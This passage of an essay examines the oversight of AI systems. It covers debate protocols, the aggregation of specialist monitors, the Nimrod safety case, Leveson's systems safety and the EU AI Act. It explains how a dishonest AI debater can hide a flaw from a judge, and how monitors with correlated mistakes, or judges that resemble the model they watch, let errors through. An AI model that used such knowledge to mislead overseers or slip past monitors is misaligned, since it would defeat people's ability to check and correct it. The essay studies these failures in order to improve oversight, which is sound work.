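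Barnes and Christiano also found a problem with arguments that people *can* write out in small steps. They tested debates in which two people defended opposite answers, mostly to physics questions, in front of a judge. The debaters split their answers into sub-claims and kept choosing one to pursue until they reached something the judge could assess. Barnes and Christiano hoped an honest debater would lead the judge to the mistake in a dishonest argument, but a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose mistake neither side could find.

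The debater chooses a sub-claim that would support her answer and has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. She then defends the sub-claim the same way. After enough repetitions, she has either reached a claim that happens to be true or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any prime factors can pick a suitable $X$ and claim that it has none below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring RSA-2048, a problem that nobody is known to have solved.

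A judge could probably see through this example, because finding factors is obviously harder than checking the test. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments. Both were long, and a single mistake could overturn either conclusion. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Even if each step independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all 1,000 are true is about 37 per cent.

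Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and they thought the problem might also limit Christiano's tree of copies. People could still trust an argument short enough for random checks to find a mistake, or one that would remain sound unless it contained many mistakes. But they believed many important decisions have no arguments of either kind.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by giving the second debater a different job. One AI system, the prover, divides its answer into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only has to assign probabilities to the sub-claims, and to various combinations of them being true or false, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one that a human can judge. The prover's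 rewards in these rounds depend on the size of the error it exposes and whether it got the direction right.

Suppose the prover makes ten sub-claims, exactly one is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points and the reward is small. If the prover does the same with that sub-claim, the next error will be at most about one point. The estimator can also assign zero probability to all ten being true, so it can reject the whole argument even though each part is probably true.

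Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can do this without much more computing power than the prover. The computation required includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims at each division. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims but more than a billion for ten, so each division has to produce only a few sub-claims.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every sub-question that its division might raise and the argument is stable. An argument is stable to degree $\rho$ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of changing from its correct value, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug are positive, the claim that most are positive has a $\rho$ of 4, however many studies there are. If ten steps all have to be true for a conclusion to hold,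 $\rho$ is 10, because a mistake in any one is enough to overturn it. The method should take less work than checking the entire argument when $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of sub-claims.

A prover whose only good argument is a long chain of indispensable steps may therefore lose even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since their method can't distinguish such an argument from a false one of the same form. The method counters dishonest debaters, but it doesn't help with honest arguments like those in the physics debates, where one mistake could invalidate the whole argument.

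The result is also a theorem, not an experiment with trained systems. Three researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version's main theorem, and they are coauthors of the July 2026 version. The proof assumes that human judgement on the smallest questions is correct, but Ought's judges often disagreed widely about a single step in an argument about a film review.

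## An AI system watched by specialist monitors

Ought's judges each checked one step of a finished argument. People who deploy an AI system may also want to check it while it works, and they can divide that job too. In a hospital where an AI system drafts prescriptions, for example, one monitor might compare each dose with the drug's normal range, another might look for drugs the patient is allergic to, and a third might check that the covering letter doesn't contain another patient's details. A monitor can be a simple program, a language model or a person. An aggregation rule combines the monitors' verdicts into one result, and a pharmacist receives it and decides what to do.

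A rule that alerts the pharmacist whenever any monitor flags a prescription passes on everything the monitors detect, but the false alarms add up. Three monitors that each flag one harmless prescription in ten, independently of one another, would interrupt her for 27.1 per cent of the harmless ones ($1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$), and she might soon start dismissing alerts unread. Requiring two flags would reduce this to 2.8 per cent. But counting votes makes sense only when all the monitors check for the same problem, and here only one checks for allergies, so the rule would ignore its warning whenever no other monitor flagged the same prescription.

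### Three monitors, one question

Suppose, then, that three monitors all judge whether a dose is safe, and that each is right 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is

$$3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 + 0.9^3 = 0.243 + 0.729 = 0.972.$$

The majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time, so it makes fewer than a third as many mistakes as a single monitor. That gain depends on how the monitors' mistakes overlap, even when each monitor is still right 90 per cent of the time.

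| How the mistakes overlap | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| No two monitors are ever wrong about the same case | 100% |
| The mistakes are independent | 97.2% |
| Half of each monitor's mistakes are on cases that defeat all three, and the rest are independent | 94.2% |
| All three make exactly the same mistakes | 90% |

When the monitors share half their mistakes, a unanimous verdict is right only about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent when their mistakes are independent. The pharmacist sees three monitors agreeing in both cases, so she can't tell from their agreement which case she is in.

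Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of real language models overlap. They started from an existing measure,

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often that would happen by chance. Two independent models that are each 90 per cent accurate would match 82 per cent of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), so a high rate of agreement proves little by itself. Two of the monitors with half-shared mistakes would match 90.5 per cent of the time, which gives a $k$ of about 0.47. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to take account of how confident the models are and whether they give the same wrong answer.

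The researchers then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, though the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51 per cent to 41. This suggests that a monitor similar to the system it watches may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

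Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers, so a hospital can't assume that buying its monitors from three companies will make them independent. These are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models that have since been overtaken, so they don't provide exact figures for today's monitors. But a hospital could measure the overlap itself by giving its monitors the same cases and comparing their mistakes.

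### Two laboratories and a transplant

Better or more varied monitors would help with shared mistakes, but they may not help at all when the danger is a joint property, visible only to someone who considers several facts together.

Suppose everyone has one of two equally common tissue types, A or B, and a transplant is dangerous exactly when the donor and the recipient have different types. (Real tissue matching involves many more types.) One laboratory tests the donor and another tests the recipient, and neither makes mistakes. The donor's laboratory finds type A. Since half of all recipients are type B, it correctly estimates the risk at 50 per cent. It would have given the same estimate for a donor of type B. The recipient's laboratory also estimates the risk at 50 per cent, whichever type it finds.

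If the laboratories report only their estimates, the surgeon receives two estimates of 50 per cent and knows no more than she did before the tests. If they report the types, she knows for certain whether the transplant is dangerous. In information theory terms, each type alone carries no information about the danger, but the two together carry the one bit needed to settle the question. No rule for combining the estimates could recover that bit, because both estimates are 50 per cent whatever the types are.

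When one type is more common, the estimates do carry some information, but they can be badly misleading. If 80 per cent of people are type A, the laboratories will report these risks:

| Donor | Recipient | Donor laboratory's estimate | Recipient laboratory's estimate | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 20% | 20% | Safe |
| A | B | 20% | 80% | Dangerous |
| B | A | 80% | 20% | Dangerous |
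| B | B | 80% | 80% | Safe |

When both people are type B, two laboratories that make no mistakes each report a high risk for a transplant that is safe. A surgeon who knew how common the types were could infer the types from the estimates. But a rule that averaged the estimates would rank this transplant as more dangerous than one between people whose types don't match.

The hospital's monitors could fail in a similar way. A dose may be within the normal range, and the patient's kidney function may be poor but stable. Neither fact alone warrants an alert, but together they may mean that the drug will build up in her blood. Checks on single steps can also miss problems that are visible only across a whole sequence of actions.

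On the *Palau*, the pelorus operators reported bearings rather than opinions about whether the ship was off course, so the plotter could combine what they had seen. The laboratories should report types for the same reason. Comparing two letters takes no understanding, so a very simple program could do it, but whoever decided what the laboratories should report needed to understand transplants.

### A verdict that no monitor reached

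Even when monitors report their findings, the designer of the aggregation rule can face an awkward choice. Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed the problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), building on legal scholars' work about courts with several judges. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is too high for a patient if and only if both her kidneys work poorly and the drug leaves the body through them. Three monitors each judge both premises and draw the conclusion that follows.

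| | Do her kidneys work poorly? | Does the drug leave through the kidneys? | Is the dose too high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Monitor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every monitor is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit proved more generally that no rule for combining verdicts can take any consistent sets of verdicts as input, treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and always give a complete and consistent result.

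The hospital therefore has to give something up. It could let the monitors vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the result, which means treating premises and conclusions differently. Or it could let them vote only on the conclusion, but then it would have no agreed reason for its decision.

The choice affects how many dangerous doses get through. Suppose the dose is too high, and each monitor judges each premise independently with 90 per cent accuracy. Voting on the premises gives the right conclusion 94.5 per cent of the time ($0.972^2$). A single monitor gets both premises right only 81 per cent of the time, so voting on the conclusion gives the right answer about 90.5 per cent of the time. When only one premise is true, voting on the premises gives slightly more false alarms, 2.7 per cent compared with 2.3. In a hospital, catching more dangerous doses seems worth the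 extra false alarms.

If there is also a third premise, such as that the treatment lasts long enough for the drug to build up, each monitor might reject a different premise. Two of the three monitors would still accept each premise, so the rule would yield the conclusion that the dose is too high, even though all three monitors reject that conclusion. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group which reasons from its collective premises in this way can be an agent in its own right, with attitudes that don't simply mirror those of its members.

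In that example, the panel did reach a conclusion that none of its monitors reached. But a few lines of code can apply the rule, and any of the monitors could have followed the logic. The example is better evidence that a verdict can belong to the panel as a whole than that the panel understands kidneys.

### Does the arrangement understand what it watches?

The hospital's arrangement might understand prescriptions, or it might understand the AI system that writes them. A pharmacist with thirty years of experience understands prescriptions very well but may have no idea why the system chose a particular drug or how its choices would change if the hospital opened a children's ward.

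With prescriptions, what the arrangement can do beyond its parts depends on what the monitors report. If they report that the patient's kidneys work poorly and that the drug leaves the body through them, the arrangement can also tell the pharmacist that its objection would no longer apply if the kidneys recovered. It can then answer at least one narrow what-if question, which it couldn't do if the monitors sent only "safe" or "unsafe". Even if the hospital's records contain every relevant fact, those facts don't help unless someone combines them, as with the tellers' separate facts at the bank.

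The arrangement contains much less knowledge about the AI system. Each monitor inspects the system's output, and none of them represents how that output depends on the system's training, its instructions or the patients it has seen. The monitors can become very good at catching bad prescriptions without anything in the arrangement grasping why the system writes them. This does not count as understanding the system on any of the three accounts, though the hospital may not need to understand it.

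### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry. Much of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concerns how the work of checking the aircraft's safety was divided.

Under military regulations introduced in 2002, the Nimrod needed a safety case, a document that identifies the ways an aircraft could cause a catastrophe and assesses what has been done about them. BAE Systems, a defence company, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. Another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in its executive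 summary.

The fire had a joint cause. The aircraft's makers fitted a hot-air duct around 1969, added another hot duct to it around 1979, and fitted permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling around 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the hot ducting. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that the pipes were at 400 degrees and that the compartment had no fire suppression system. Hot pipes and a fuel overflow are each much less dangerous without the other.

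BAE had considered the fuel and the pipes together, and had listed the risk of a fire at the duct as Hazard H73. It left 40 per cent of its hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work, and according to Haddon-Cave it deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The MOD's team didn't read the reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

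The Nimrod is only partly like the transplant, and partly like a panel whose members share their mistakes. Two of the three organisations relied on the third instead of looking for themselves, so three signatures gave little more assurance than one. All three also assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years, and Haddon-Cave thinks this turned the exercise into paperwork.

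The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, might have known better, but none of them had helped to draw up the safety case and very few knew that it existed. In its chapter on organisational causes, *The Nimrod Review* describes an MOD preoccupied with cutting its output costs by 20 per cent, although a 1998 report on the Nimrod had drawn attention to low staffing and declining experience.

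An inquiry that knows which hazard caused a fire can find it in a list more easily than people who face the whole list before the fire. But hindsight doesn't explain why an adviser would approve reports it hadn't read. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. If he is right, nobody needed extraordinary insight, but somebody had to read what the others had written and ask what it meant for the aircraft.

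Engineers have a standard way to look for hazards of this kind. ASEMS Online's *Zonal Hazard Analysis*, part of the MOD's safety guidance, recommends examining an aircraft or ship one area at a time, as well as one system at a time. It warns that a system with a relatively low risk in isolation may create new hazards next to another system. For example, an electrical junction box and a water pipe may each be harmless on their own, but an engineer who inspects the area will notice if the box is directly under the pipe.

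This also makes the search manageable. A mind with a hundred modules would have thousands of pairs to check, but an engineer can mostly ignore pairs of parts that are far apart. AI monitors have no equivalent of a fuselage compartment, so someone has to choose another way to group their findings. The hospital could group them by patient, which would put the findings about the dose and the kidneys together. Choosing that grouping already takes some understanding of which facts are likely to matter to one another.

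### Safety as a property of the whole

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, holds that safety is a property of systems, not components. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she discusses an accident at a chemical plant where a computer controlled the valves on a reactor. The programmers had to program it to leave everything as it was and sound an alarm whenever a fault occurred. The computer had just added a catalyst and begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

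The computer did what its programmers had intended, and the valves worked as commanded. Leveson concludes that reliable components aren't sufficient for a safe system. They aren't necessary either, because a system can still be safe if an unreliable component fails harmlessly. It makes little sense to ask whether a valve is safe without knowing what flows through it and what happens when it closes. On her view, certifying a system because every component has passed its test is a version of the fallacy of composition.

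Checking components is still useful. Fuel couplings that never leaked would have removed one possible source of the fuel on the Nimrod, and a monitor that catches most overdoses saves lives even if it doesn't take kidney function into account. But Leveson claims that such checks can't show that the whole system is safe unless someone has also examined how the components affect one another.

Leveson instead treats safety as a matter of control. A controller has to keep the system within limits, such as a maximum temperature for the reactor, and to do that it needs a model of the process it controls. Nothing in the reactor's computer represented the danger of having a catalyst without cooling water. The controller can be a program or a person, so Leveson doesn't require any person to understand everything. But a model that shows how one part of a process affects another is close to what Freeborn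 calls understanding.

### When catching failures is enough

Many people would say that the hospital needs only reliable detection. A smoke detector protects families without understanding fire. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls the ability to detect failures the *sine qua non* of all oversight. The hospital can also measure how reliable detection is. If testers plant 3,000 dangerous prescriptions at random and the monitors catch every one, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that the monitors miss fewer than one in 1,000 prescriptions of that kind.

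The difficulty lies in the last three words of that guarantee, which limit it to dangers like those the testers thought of planting, in patients like those they used. Similarly, whoever put a smoke detector in the hall and a carbon monoxide detector beside the boiler had to know that boilers can produce a gas that smoke detectors can't detect.

The organisation Transluce trains specialised AI agents to oversee other AI systems. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce argues that overseers should look at the whole system as people actually use it, not just the model, and should keep measuring how close it is to failing. Transluce's "investigator agents" search for situations in which a model shows a particular kind of bad behaviour. They can find dangers that no tester would have planted, including very rare ones.

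But someone first has to say what to search for, and Schwettmann notes that people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy, for example. The search also finds situations in which the behaviour can occur, but doesn't show how often users will encounter them. Measuring that frequency requires real usage data or realistic simulated users. She calls oversight a problem of collective sense-making as well as measurement.

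Detection alone therefore seems to be enough when people already know the dangers well, each danger shows up in something a monitor receives, and the system and its users don't change much. A bank reporting cash withdrawals over a fixed limit comes close to meeting these conditions, but a hospital with a new AI system doesn't.

### What the overseer has to grasp

Manheim and Homewood say that meaningful oversight requires more than detection. It also requires a person with a sufficient understanding of the system, which generally covers its inputs and outputs, its components, how its subsystems interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change.

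They give a good reason, which is that further review can help when a human reviewer misses a mistake through inattention, but not when she doesn't understand enough to recognise that kind of mistake. The earlier examples differ in the same way. Adding a second and third monitor improves on one that is right 90 per cent of the time, but the surgeon would learn nothing from a thousand more laboratories that each test one person and report 50 per cent.

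European law also asks for some understanding. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
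- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

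The European Commission's original 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The final wording is more realistic and doesn't require them to understand the whole system. Someone can know that a system is unreliable for patients under twelve without knowing why. Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for assuming, without evidence, that human oversight will be effective, and for leaving standards bodies to define what overseers must be able to do. A person employed to approve the system's proposals may satisfy a rule on paper without changing what the system does.

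Some systems act too fast for anyone to understand what they are doing in time. Manheim and Homewood point out that when a language model changes the code of a complex program, even the program's developers often can't tell what the change will affect. They conclude that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, and that a developer should then say so instead of adding a human to the process for show.

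A more modest requirement seems both possible and useful. The pharmacist, or someone she can ask, needs to know what each monitor receives, which dangers none of them could detect, and when their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. This is knowledge of the monitoring more than of the AI system, and without it she can't tell whether a lack of alarms means there is no danger. Like the officer who checked the chart on the *Palau*, she doesn't need to be able to do every job herself, let alone trace the system's circuits.

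### Can a document hold the connections?

If nobody can keep all of this in mind, the hospital could write it down. The MOD's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, explains how. A safety case begins with a claim about the whole, such as that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. That claim rests on narrower claims, and these rest on others, until each has evidence behind it. For instance, the claim that aircrew are competent might rest on claims that they have the right qualifications, have flown recently enough and pass regular assessments. Their logbooks help show that they have flown recently, provided a supervisor checks the logbooks every month.

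A document like this can make up for the narrow knowledge of the people who contribute to it. The person who checks the logbooks doesn't have to understand the whole argument, but the argument shows what depends on her check. If she finds a gap in the records, someone can follow the links upwards and see which claims have lost their support.

According to the manual, an organisation must work out the argument before dividing up the work. If it assigns responsibility for evidence too early, people will work in "stovepipes" without knowing what evidence the case needs or why. Each will collect the documents he already has and declare his own area in order. The resulting argument will be the best anyone can make from the available evidence, but it may fall well short of showing that the aircraft is safe. A panel of monitors chosen because they were already on the market would have the same weakness.

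Manheim and Homewood say that an AI system's developer must argue, possibly in a safety case, that its oversight is sufficient for the risks. They suggest recording, for each method of supervision, which risks it covers, what has to be true for it to work, how it can fail and when someone will review it. For the hospital's dose monitor, the entry on how it can fail would list patients with poor kidney function. That might prompt somebody to connect the monitor to the kidney results.

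The Nimrod's safety case made matters worse by giving people false confidence. Haddon-Cave says such documents were often long, obscure and written by consultants who had never seen the aircraft. Their writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. Auditors checked that the process had taken place, but not whether the argument was sound. A judge shown one well-written step at a time would have been no more likely to notice the flaws, just as the judges of the physics debates couldn't find the faulty step in a long argument.

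Even so, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended keeping them but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The MOD's manual likewise says that an argument by one expert in safety-case software will never be as robust as one by a team that includes operators and maintainers.

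These recommendations seem right to treat the document as an aid to people's thinking, not a replacement for it. A safety case can record a connection that somebody has made and show it to people who would have missed it, but people still have to notice new ones. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain or after a sensor fails. If the company starts using the car to take children to school, the sentence about the passenger will still be in the file, but someone has to remember why it is there and realize that the children can't take over.
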